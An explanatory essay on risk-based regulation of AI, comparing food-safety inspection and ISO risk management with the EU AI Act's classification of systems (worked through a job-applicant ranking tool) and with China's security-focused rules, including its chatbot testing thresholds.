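# Risk-based regulation of AI and the limits of governing AI through risk control

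## What risk-based regulation means and why AI regulators adopted it

Risk-based regulation sets the strictness of rules, or the use of a regulator's resources, according to assessed risk. Governments have long used it for food, banking, medicine and the environment, and most governments that now regulate artificial intelligence use it there too. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter requirements for riskier AI systems. In the United States, the federal standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Both treat AI as a source of possible harms that people can identify, estimate, reduce and, below some level, accept.

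### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. *Hazard vs. Risk*, a short explainer by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), gives the example of a shark in the sea, which is a hazard, while swimming with the shark is a risk. Extending the example, the bite is the harm, meaning damage that has actually occurred. EFSA defines risk by the likelihood of harm alone, while the AI Act combines the probability of a harm with its severity, which is the usual sense in AI regulation. Under the AI Act's definition, a minor bite and the loss of a leg are very different risks even if they are equally likely.

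Distinguishing these terms is useful because reducing a hazard may not reduce the harm much. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University uses Hurricane Katrina as an example. The levee failure was seen as the hazard, so the recovery effort produced a flood-control system that cost $14.5 billion. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and a better levee does not repair either. According to the essay, AI policy repeats this mistake when developers fix one component, usually the model, and nobody checks whether fewer people get hurt.

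A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The language models behind chatbots are an example. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. These models are more complicated than the shark example because each use brings different hazards, and the developer will not have thought of them all.

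### Three practices under one name

Fry (2025) compared food safety with financial supervision in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* and concluded that "risk-based" does not refer to a single agreed set of practices. At least three quite different practices go by that name.

A legislature can tailor rules to risk, for example by imposing duties on software for screening job applicants that it doesn't impose on spam filters. An inspectorate can concentrate its inspections on the worst risks, so it might visit one restaurant twice as often as another under the same hygiene law. Or the state can require firms to manage risk themselves by identifying their own risks, choosing their own controls and keeping records of both. Scholars call this last approach management-based regulation. It differs from a speed limit, which prescribes conduct, and from an emissions cap, which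 prescribes a result.

The AI Act combines more than one of these approaches. It sorts AI systems into risk tiers and requires providers of high-risk systems to run risk management. Combining them is legitimate, but it makes it easy to confuse evidence for one approach with evidence for another. For example, evidence that targeted inspections make restaurants safer doesn't show that an AI developer will manage its own risks well.

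### Five tasks, worked through food safety

Two scholars at the London School of Economics gave the classic account of what a risk-based regulator does. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, start from a plain fact of administrative life: regulators have more rules than they can enforce in every firm all the time. They have always picked and chosen. A risk-based framework makes the picking explicit, and it begins with the risks to be managed, not the rules to be enforced. Black and Baldwin found five core elements in such frameworks, which Fry restates as five tasks. The regulator must

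1. settle its objectives, and so say what is at risk;
2. decide how much risk it will tolerate;
3. assess the hazards and the likelihood of harm;
4. score or rank firms and activities;
5. tie inspectors and other resources to the scores.

The tasks of risk-based regulation are easiest to carry out in food safety, because laboratories can measure the hazard. The objective is to protect consumers' health, and one threat to it is *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that grows in some ready-to-eat foods and kills a large share of the people it makes seriously ill.

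The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024) applies a limit of 100 colony-forming units (roughly, live bacteria) of *Listeria monocytogenes* per gram of ready-to-eat food, on the reasoning that most people could be harmed only by food above that concentration. The allowance excludes food for infants and for special medical purposes, because infants and people with weakened immune systems cannot safely eat any of the bacteria. Since 1 July 2026, if a producer cannot demonstrate that its food will stay under the limit for its whole shelf life, the bacteria must be undetectable in a 25-gram sample for as long as the food is on the market. Previously, that stricter test applied only until the food left the producer's control.

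Food inspection in England is a clear example of assessment and scoring. Under the Food Standards Agency's *Food Law Code of Practice (England)*, local council inspectors give each food business points for risk, and the total determines how often it is inspected. An ordinary high-street restaurant gets 30 points for cooking and handling high-risk food and 5 for serving mostly local customers, which makes 35 before the inspector assesses its standards. Good marks for hygiene, the building and management add 5 each. The total of 50 puts the restaurant in category D, with an inspection at least every 24 months. If standards slip to 15 for hygiene, 15 for the building and 20 for management, the total rises to 85, which means category B and an inspection at least every 12 months. A significant risk that dangerous bacteria will contaminate ready-to-eat food adds another 20 and moves the restaurant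 to category A, with an inspection every six months.

Some businesses can never score low. A care-home kitchen cooking for more than twenty elderly residents gets 22 extra points because its customers are vulnerable, so its minimum score is 57 and it is inspected at least every 18 months, even with a perfect record. Black and Baldwin similarly distinguish inherent risk, which comes from the nature of the business, from management and control risk, which comes from how people run it. The points are not probabilities, and a score of 80 does not mean twice the danger of 40. Black and Baldwin also warn that a definite score can hide the assessor's doubts.

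Risk-based inspection also depends on having enough inspectors. In *Local authority performance update*, a report to the agency's board, Barnhouse (2026) wrote that councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland had carried out about 69% of hygiene interventions at rated premises by April 2026, up from 62% a year earlier. Councils do still prioritise by risk when under pressure. In a separate Welsh programme, which covers food standards such as labelling, they completed 97% of interventions at the highest-risk premises and 34% at those in the lowest of three categories. But a scoring system can only rank businesses that someone has visited, and about 36,000 of the 590,000 food businesses across the three countries had no rating, which Barnhouse described as a significant level of unknown risk to public health.

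Black and Baldwin reserve the word "tasks" for what a regulator does after setting its objectives: detecting bad behaviour, developing a response, enforcing it, assessing whether it worked and modifying the approach. Food regulators can do all of these, including assessment. *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses report*, by the EU's food safety authority (EFSA) and disease-control centre (ECDC), recorded 3,041 confirmed cases of invasive listeriosis in 2024, or 0.69 per 100,000 people. Fewer than 1% of samples exceeded the 100-unit limit in every category of ready-to-eat food except fermented sausages, where 3% did. Such figures also inform changes to the law. The Commission cited a 15.9% rise in cases between 2021 and 2022 when it tightened the *Listeria* rule.

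AI regulators have nothing comparable. When the Commission drafted the AI Act, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

### The risk-management cycle

In the restaurant example, a public official assesses the risk, whereas AI law mostly leaves that to the firm. The method firms use has a standard form, and the best-known version is in *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization guideline that managers know as ISO 31000. The process is a loop, which a company selling software to rank job applicants might follow like this.

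The company first fixes the scope, the context and the criteria: which product, which customers, which laws, and how much risk is too much. It then carries out a risk assessment in three steps. Staff identify risks by listing what could go wrong, for instance that the software marks women down because past hires were mostly men. They analyse each risk by estimating how likely it is and how bad it would be. They evaluate the risks by comparing those estimates with the criteria and deciding which ones need work. The company then treats those risks, and might retrain the model, add human review, restrict who may buy the product or drop it. Throughout, the company monitors and reviews the results, keeps records, and consults the people with a stake in the outcome. It repeats the process when there is a new version of the software or a rejected applicant complains.

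ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, applies similar thinking to product safety. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote it for people who draft technical standards. In the process it describes, the designer assesses the risk, reduces it, and evaluates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards. The designer repeats these steps until the residual risk is tolerable, then validates the result.

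A company can follow every step of the loop and still set lenient criteria. It also has no certificate to lose, because ISO says that ISO 31000 offers guidance to organisations of any size or sector and cannot be used for certification. The AI Act nonetheless builds the same loop into law. Fry describes the duty on providers of high-risk systems as a continuous process over the product's life, covering intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

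### From British over-regulation to AI law

According to Fry, risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s as a response to a perceived crisis of over-regulation. From the start, policymakers promised to focus regulation where it was most needed and to interfere less with industry elsewhere.

The turning point was the Hampton Review of 2005, a report for the British government on inspection and enforcement. It praised the risk frameworks that the food, environment, workplace-safety and financial regulators had already built and recommended that every agency adopt one. The government then required regulators by law to do so. According to *Driving priorities* (Baldwin and Black, 2016), risk-based regulation also became a key part of the regulatory agenda of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and of many of its members. Much of the spread came from regulators copying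 one another. Australia's financial regulator drew on the Canadian and British frameworks, and regulators in the Netherlands and Indonesia then adapted the Australian one.

Black and Baldwin, writing just after the 2007–9 financial crisis, recorded a widespread perception that risk-based regulation in Britain had "signally failed" to protect the public from the banks' collapse. They wanted to repair the approach rather than abandon it, and asked regulators to watch how firms behave, how their own regulatory tools interact and how risks change. Governments also kept the approach, and the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* still recommends risk-based enforcement and inspections. The same publication notes that fewer than half of OECD members build clear benchmarks into new rules, so many of them will struggle to tell whether the approach is working.

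Risk-based regulation entered AI law partly through data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 requires impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data. According to Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, the AI Act then borrowed from European product-safety law and from the British model. Her article *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) draws on the draft Act and a group of American laws and proposals, and it remains the fullest treatment of what legislators took on when they chose this approach.

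### Why it appeals to AI regulators

Politicians most often argue for risk-based regulation on grounds of proportionality. AI covers everything from spam filters to software that helps decide who gets hospital care, and a single set of duties would be too strict for spam filters or too weak for hospital software. Matching duties to risk lets the state act on threats to life and fundamental rights while harmless products go to market freely.

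Limited resources strengthen the argument. If food inspectors with decades of practice cannot visit every kitchen on time, a new AI office will not examine every model. It is also short of expertise, because the people who understand a given system best usually work for the company that built it. Some scholars discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay conclude that the only realistic strategy is to make developers manage their own risks. The essay responds that developers' expertise is necessary but insufficient, since firms lack independence and tend to fit new duties into old routines. There is a small reason for caution in food safety, where EFSA and ECDC report that official samples from slaughterhouses tested positive for *Salmonella* more often than the businesses' own samples did.

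The strongest argument for risk-based regulation is that lawsuits over injuries caused by AI can come too late or never come. Kaminski gives several reasons. The victim has to prove what caused the harm, although the system is technically and legally opaque. The programmer may not have been able to foresee the harm. Expert witnesses are expensive. Many AI harms are spread across large numbers of people, none of whom has lost enough to sue, and some harms have not fully developed while the evidence is fresh. Rules that apply in advance avoid many of these problems. They can change how a company designs a system before anyone is hurt, and they protect people who would never know they had a claim.

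This is a good argument for acting early, and Kaminski accepts it within its limits, but it is a less complete argument for using risk assessment to do so. As Kaminski notes, we can predict that AI systems will fail without being able to predict how. The opacity that causes claimants to lose in court also makes it harder for officials and engineers to estimate the risk beforehand.

### Kaminski's four models and the choice behind them

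Part of the trouble is that legislators who agree on "risk regulation" may have different things in mind. Kaminski separates four models.

Quantitative risk assessment developed in American administrative law between the 1960s and the 1980s. An agency formally defines and measures a harm, typically weighs costs against benefits, and regulates based on the figures. The model for democratic oversight is the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that lets the public read and dispute an environmental impact statement before a project begins. The British model, set out in the Hampton Review, allocates regulatory resources by risk. Companies use enterprise risk management internally to avoid losses and penalties, and governments encourage it with guidance, safe harbours or the threat of enforcement.

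Kaminski places the AI Act in the British tradition and NIST's framework in the corporate one. Democratic oversight appeared mainly in bills, so most of what happens under AI risk regulation stays inside companies. A 2021 Washington State bill, for example, would have opened draft assessments to public comment, but it never became law.

The models can conflict. Democratic oversight needs openness, but a company that must publish every risk it finds has a reason to look less hard, which can undermine the candour that enterprise risk management depends on. Public consultation is also too slow and costly to repeat throughout a product's life, whereas a company's internal review has to be continuous. The models are easily confused. An impact assessment, for example, may be a public document meant to start an argument, a diluted form of licensing overseen by a central regulator, or a private management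 tool. Campaigners who ask for one of these and get another feel cheated, even if nobody has acted in bad faith.

Kaminski argues more broadly that treating AI harms as risks is a choice. Lawmakers could have described the same injuries as wrongs to individuals, or as reasons to keep a technology off the market. Calling them risks brings what Kaminski terms "policy baggage". Regulators tend to assume that the technology will be used and try to fix it, and they are better at handling harms that can be counted. Political decisions start to look technical. Injured people usually receive no compensation, because risk regulation, unlike liability, is not set up to provide it.

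Kaminski's most telling case is NarxCare, software that supports American programmes for monitoring prescriptions of addictive drugs and helps doctors and pharmacists spot patients who may be misusing opioids. Critics have shown that such screening flags some cancer patients for "doctor shopping" because they have to see several specialists, and that other inputs may count against women and people of colour. A patient refused pain relief has suffered a concrete, individual injury, yet the debate is mostly about reducing bias in the scores. Few people seriously propose ending the monitoring programmes, although one scholar Kaminski cites found no scientific indication that they reduce overdose deaths or improve patients' outcomes.

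The thesis describes a tendency, and there are counterexamples in which risk-based laws ban things outright. Kaminski's own broad definition of risk regulation includes the Delaney Clause of 1958, a US rule that banned food additives that research showed might cause cancer. The AI Act also prohibits some practices. The NarxCare story does show how rarely people consider stopping once they are busy mitigating risks, which seems to me a matter of habit more than logic.

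In a shorter paper for Lawfare, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Kaminski's own remedy is to keep risk regulation and supplement the impact assessment with other tools.

### How dominant the approach is

Kaminski wrote that lawmakers around the world were "converging" on risk regulation, but the evidence came from Europe and the United States and included several American bills that failed. Fry later listed Australia, Canada and the United States as following the EU's lead, but Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives broader and stronger examples, including a unanimous UN General Assembly resolution and President Biden's rules on federal agencies' own use of AI, which the Trump administration left in place.

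Neither Britain nor Japan copied the AI Act. The British government's 2023 white paper proposed no general AI statute and instead gave existing regulators five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to apply in their own sectors. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use. It relies on guidance and cooperation, and sets no fines for companies that don't comply.

Britain and Japan still approach AI in terms of risk. The British regulators who received those principles have had a duty to work in a risk-based way since the Hampton reforms, and the government's AI Security Institute studies the risks of advanced models. Japan's 2024 guidelines for business explicitly recommend a risk-based approach. The claim that risk-based regulation is dominant is too strong if it means binding law that sorts AI into tiers, and the EU is closer to an exception than a template. But it is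 a good description of how officials and companies are expected to reason about AI, including in countries that have declined to legislate.

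## How the EU AI Act sorts systems by intended use

Which of the AI Act's rules apply to a system depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Article 3(2), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as probability combined with severity, but nobody has to estimate either to find out which rules apply. The provider is the body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer is a body that uses the system in its own work.

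A company that sells software for ranking players in an amateur chess league has few duties under the Act, but it would have many if it sold nearly the same software for ranking job applicants.

### From banned practices to spam filters

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page shows four levels of risk as a pyramid. The top level contains nine banned practices. Two involve manipulation, either through deception or by exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty. Two involve judging people, either through social scoring or by predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality. Four involve faces and bodies: scraping facial images indiscriminately to build a recognition database, inferring emotions at work or in schools, using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or political opinion, and police use of biometrics to identify people in real time in public places,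 apart from some listed exceptions. The ninth, which legislators added in 2026, covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented.

Some of these bans still depend on how likely harm is. The Act bans a manipulative system only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Police may use live identification to find a trafficking victim, stop an imminent attack or locate a suspect in a serious crime, normally after a judge or independent authority has approved it. The ban on scraping faces has no harm test because legislators decided that the practice was unacceptable however low the risk in a particular case.

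Most of the Act's text deals with the next category, high-risk systems. Below them are systems with transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. A system can belong to two categories. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job candidates is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure candidates know it is a machine.

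Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, has no specific requirements. Providers and deployers must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Act no longer requires them to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. General-purpose models have separate rules based on capability.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route, in Article 6(1), relies on existing product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law for that product requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Since an amendment in 2026, software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger would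 count as a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not.

The second route, in Article 6(2), covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area includes particular uses, such as scoring exams in education.

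A system on the list can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
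- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a common format might be exempt from the high-risk category, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work.

The provider, the company selling the system, decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask. The exemption is one of the few points where the actual risk of a particular system affects its category.

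### A tool that ranks job applicants

A company might sell software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Annex III covers recruitment and selection systems, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The software does both, and it does not qualify for the exemption because it also profiles applicants.

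Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. The company is therefore unlikely to avoid this classification by arguing that a human recruiter always decides. If the recruiter interviews only the ten highest-ranked applicants, everyone else is rejected because of the ranking.

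Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 9 will require the company to run the risk-management loop that ISO 31000 only recommends. The loop must cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as rejecting low-ranked applicants without opening their applications. It must also cover any further risks found in data from customers' use of the tool. The company must then adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

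The company must first reduce risks through design changes, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the remaining risks and give customers information and, where appropriate, training. Before sale, it must test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. It must also judge the residual risk "acceptable", a word the Act does not define.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It therefore requires the company to consider how to make its rankings fairer, but not whether ranking people by machine is worth doing. This is the tendency Kaminski described, in which regulators assume that a technology will be used and try to fix it.

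Other articles require the training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must examine it for bias. This examination should reveal the problem if past hires were mostly men. Checking for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, which European law normally protects strictly. The Act lets the company use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and the company must delete it after correcting the bias. The company must also write technical documentation and instructions, build in automatic logging and human oversight, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity, and run a quality management system.

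Before selling the tool, the company must show that it meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI. The ranking company will therefore check its own work, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark familiar from toys and kettles, and register the tool. It must then monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. For a large company, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

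The employer that buys the tool is a deployer and has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system.

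### The same task with a general chatbot

Instead of the employer buying a ranking tool, a recruiter might upload 200 CVs to a general chatbot and ask for the best ten. The applicants would face much the same risk, and possibly a greater one if nobody has tested the chatbot for this task. But who has which duties to them would now depend on how the chatbot's maker has described its product.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. The chatbot's maker is then the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of the ranking company, and the employer remains a deployer. A line in the terms of service forbidding use in recruitment will not protect the maker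 if its advertising shows recruiters using the product. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and points out that many providers explicitly mention recruitment in their marketing.

If a chatbot's maker clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials, the provider's duties can move to an employer that uses it for recruitment. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on these duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The employer would then have to run risk management, write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment for the chatbot.

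Another rule in Article 25, which the Digital Omnibus reworded and expanded, makes this harder. Normally the original provider must help the new one by handing over documentation, disclosing known failures and giving technical access for testing. But it doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. So the exclusion that makes the employer responsible also lets the original provider withhold information the employer needs, such as details of the training data it has to document. In practice, the employer's only safe course is not to rank applicants with that chatbot. That may be the right result, but the recruiter with 200 CVs to read is unlikely to know about the rule.

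A software company might also build a ranking tool on another company's model. The software company is then the provider, and it must have a written agreement with the model's supplier about information and technical access.

| How the employer ranks applicants | Duties of the supplier | Duties of the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised ranking tool | Full provider duties | Deployer duties |
| Ranking tool built on another company's model | Full provider duties for the tool's seller; the model's supplier must agree in writing to assist | Deployer duties |
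| Chatbot marketed for general use | Full provider duties, on the Commission's draft reading | Deployer duties |
| Chatbot whose maker clearly excludes recruitment | No high-risk duties and no duty to assist | Probably full provider duties |

The last row includes "probably" because it is unclear when reasonably foreseeable misuse becomes a change of purpose, or whether one afternoon's work is enough. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour, which describes the recruiter's request fairly well. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

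The Commission's guidelines on classification are still a draft, and the final version will not bind the courts. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish even a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

Supervision is also split. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, generally supervises the chatbot's maker if it also built the underlying model, while a national authority supervises the employer.

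### Do the categories measure risk?

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI but argues that the Act often fails to follow it. Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, wrote the paper with support from CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies. Ebers nevertheless thinks the Act regulates some dangerous software too lightly, as well as some harmless software too heavily.

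Legislators fixed the list of high-risk uses, and Ebers found no official document explaining how they chose it. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations that used closed questions and suggested answers. During negotiations, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then added practices and uses with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

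The Act puts the ranking tool in the same category whether it sorts thirty job applications a year for a family bakery or millions for Europe's largest employers. On the Act's own definition, the second use probably poses a much greater risk, because it can harm far more people. The Act allows smaller providers simpler documentation and a lighter quality management system, but this depends on the size of the company selling the tool, and a company with ten employees could have a product that ranks millions of people.

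Ebers also objects that the Act has no proper way of weighing benefits, and would make benefit a separate test, weighed against the risks. An opaque neural network may diagnose a disease more accurately than a simpler system that doctors can understand. European law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does. This is a good criticism of the high-risk duties, though the Act does take some account of benefits elsewhere. Before adding a use to Annex III, the Commission must consider the size and likelihood of its benefits, as well as how widely people use such systems, what harm they have already caused, whether that harm is reversible and how much power the deployer has over the people affected.

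Those criteria are close to a method for judging risk, but they apply when the Commission changes the list, and nobody has shown that legislators used them to write it. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law to cover a dangerous use outside them. Ebers cites, as one example of a system that can pose real risks and still escape the high-risk duties, health software that does not legally count as a medical device.

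The main defence of a fixed list is legal certainty. A company deciding whether to build a tool that ranks job applicants needs to know its obligations before it has any customers, when it has little data on how often the tool will do harm. Under a case-by-case test, the company would make the first estimate of that harm, and it would have a strong incentive to make it low. A regulator who disagreed would have to produce a better estimate, whereas with a list the regulator only has to show that the tool ranks job applicants. Parliament and the Council relied on similar reasoning in the Digital Omnibus when they rewrote the definition of a safety component, because providers could not tell from the old one whether their systems were covered.

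Better evidence would not settle every choice in the list, either. Researchers can measure how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects people, but no measurement can establish whether losing a job unfairly is worse than breaking a wrist.

The defence works well for the specialised ranking tool but much less well for the chatbot, whose category depends on how its maker words its brochures. The Commission's draft guidelines take more than 450 numbered paragraphs to explain how to apply a single article. The exemption in Article 6(3) also requires some of the case-by-case judgement that a list is supposed to avoid.

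On balance, the list is a reasonable substitute for risk estimates that nobody could have made in 2024, but it is better understood as a list of decisions that legislators thought too important to leave to unchecked software. Ebers is right that the term "risk-based" suggests more measurement than took place.

### Missing standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act requires high-risk systems to have "sufficiently representative" data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it gives no figures for either, so engineers who know their tool is high-risk still don't know what to do. A company building a CV-ranking tool, for example, would want to know which tests to run, on how many CVs, and how large a gap between men's and women's results is too large.

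The EU expects harmonised standards to supply much of this detail. These are European technical standards. Once the EU has published their references in its Official Journal, a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. A company may choose not to follow the standards, but then it has to show in another way that its system meets the law.

The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

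The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Parliament and the Council said this was mainly because the standards and other guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Annex III systems, including the ranking tool, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

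The Commission's proposal of November 2025 tied the start date to the standards. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, a transition period would have begun once the standards and other specifications were in place, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for Annex III. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around but will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

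The postponement will affect some systems long after 2027. If a company puts the first copy of its ranking tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that tool without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could lawfully use an older ranking tool for years after its competitors' newer tools have come under the rules. Software companies update their products often, which may limit how long older tools stay exempt, but the rule gives them a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

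The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers "nudification" apps, which are sold for this purpose. It also covers systems with other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

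That second part departs from sorting systems by intended use. The maker of a general image generator can't escape the ban by describing the product as a design tool. The maker's legal position depends on what the generator can do and how good its safeguards are. Parliament and the Council mention possible measures such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse requests, screening its outputs and detecting abuse. They expect safeguards to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, whatever its maker intended it for.

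## How China regulates AI as a risk to security and social order

In China, an AI service's legal duties depend more on whether it can influence the public than on the purpose its maker declares. Many of these duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning services that can spread views or move people to act together. A chatbot open to everyone almost certainly falls into this category, but software that spots defects on a factory line does not.

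### Who and what is at risk

In Black and Baldwin's account, a regulator's first task is to decide what is at risk. China's current guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It calls for prompt action against risks to the public's lawful rights, the interests of society, national security, and the survival and development of humanity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials can use one term for a robot that crushes a worker's hand and a rumour that starts a bank run.

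Article 4 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which govern chatbots, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. It also tells providers to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and avoid harming people's health. These latter duties would be familiar to a European consumer lawyer, but the first group treats the political order itself as something that AI can damage. A Chinese provider may therefore have to prevent criticism of the government that European law protects.

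TC260's list of risks also extends to industrial policy. It includes the danger that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off chips, software and services, which would not count as a risk under the EU's AI Act.

China's rules also protect consumers and workers. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid platforms from using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. Delivery companies must protect couriers' rights when software assigns orders and calculates pay.

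### The binding rules

China has no general AI statute. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators supplement existing cybersecurity and data laws with a narrow rule for each technology or use as problems appear. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, leads most of this work.

The 2022 rules created the algorithm registry. A company whose recommendation service could sway public opinion must file within ten working days of launching it. The company describes the algorithm's type and use and submits its own security assessment of it. The public can see only a summary. The rules also require regulators to grade services by their influence on opinion, their content, the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm intervenes in users' behaviour.

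The generative AI measures took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use, such as a bank's analysts using a language model. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. Regulators softened the measures after consultation. The April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could consistently meet. Under the final text, providers must take effective steps to improve accuracy.

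China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Providers must add visible or audible labels to AI-generated content that could confuse people, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label. If they find none, they must warn viewers that the content may be synthetic if a user declares it AI-generated, or that it is suspected to be synthetic if the platform detects signs that it is. A user can ask a provider for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep records for at least six months.

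The amended Cybersecurity Law brought AI into a national statute on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety regulation. The article places no specific duty on companies, so the law's new penalties probably matter more to them. Fines for the most serious breaches, including failure to remove banned content, now reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The generative AI measures refer to this law for their penalties.

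### How a chatbot reaches the public

A company that wants to release a general chatbot in China has to start by checking its training data. TC260 set thresholds for these checks in a technical document issued in February 2024, and a national standard took over its role in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, staff had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. The company could not use a source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful.

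The company then had to test the model's answers using a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The bank needed at least 50 questions on each risk to political and social order and each type of discrimination, and at least 20 on every other risk. Staff drew 1,000 questions at random, and 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. In separate tests, the chatbot had to decline at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all.

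These are risk acceptance criteria, or stated limits above which a risk is not tolerated. They are more definite than anything in the AI Act, which does not define "acceptable". But the figures measure only how often the model gives a bad answer, so an ethnic slur and a call to overthrow the state each count as one failure, regardless of how much harm would follow.

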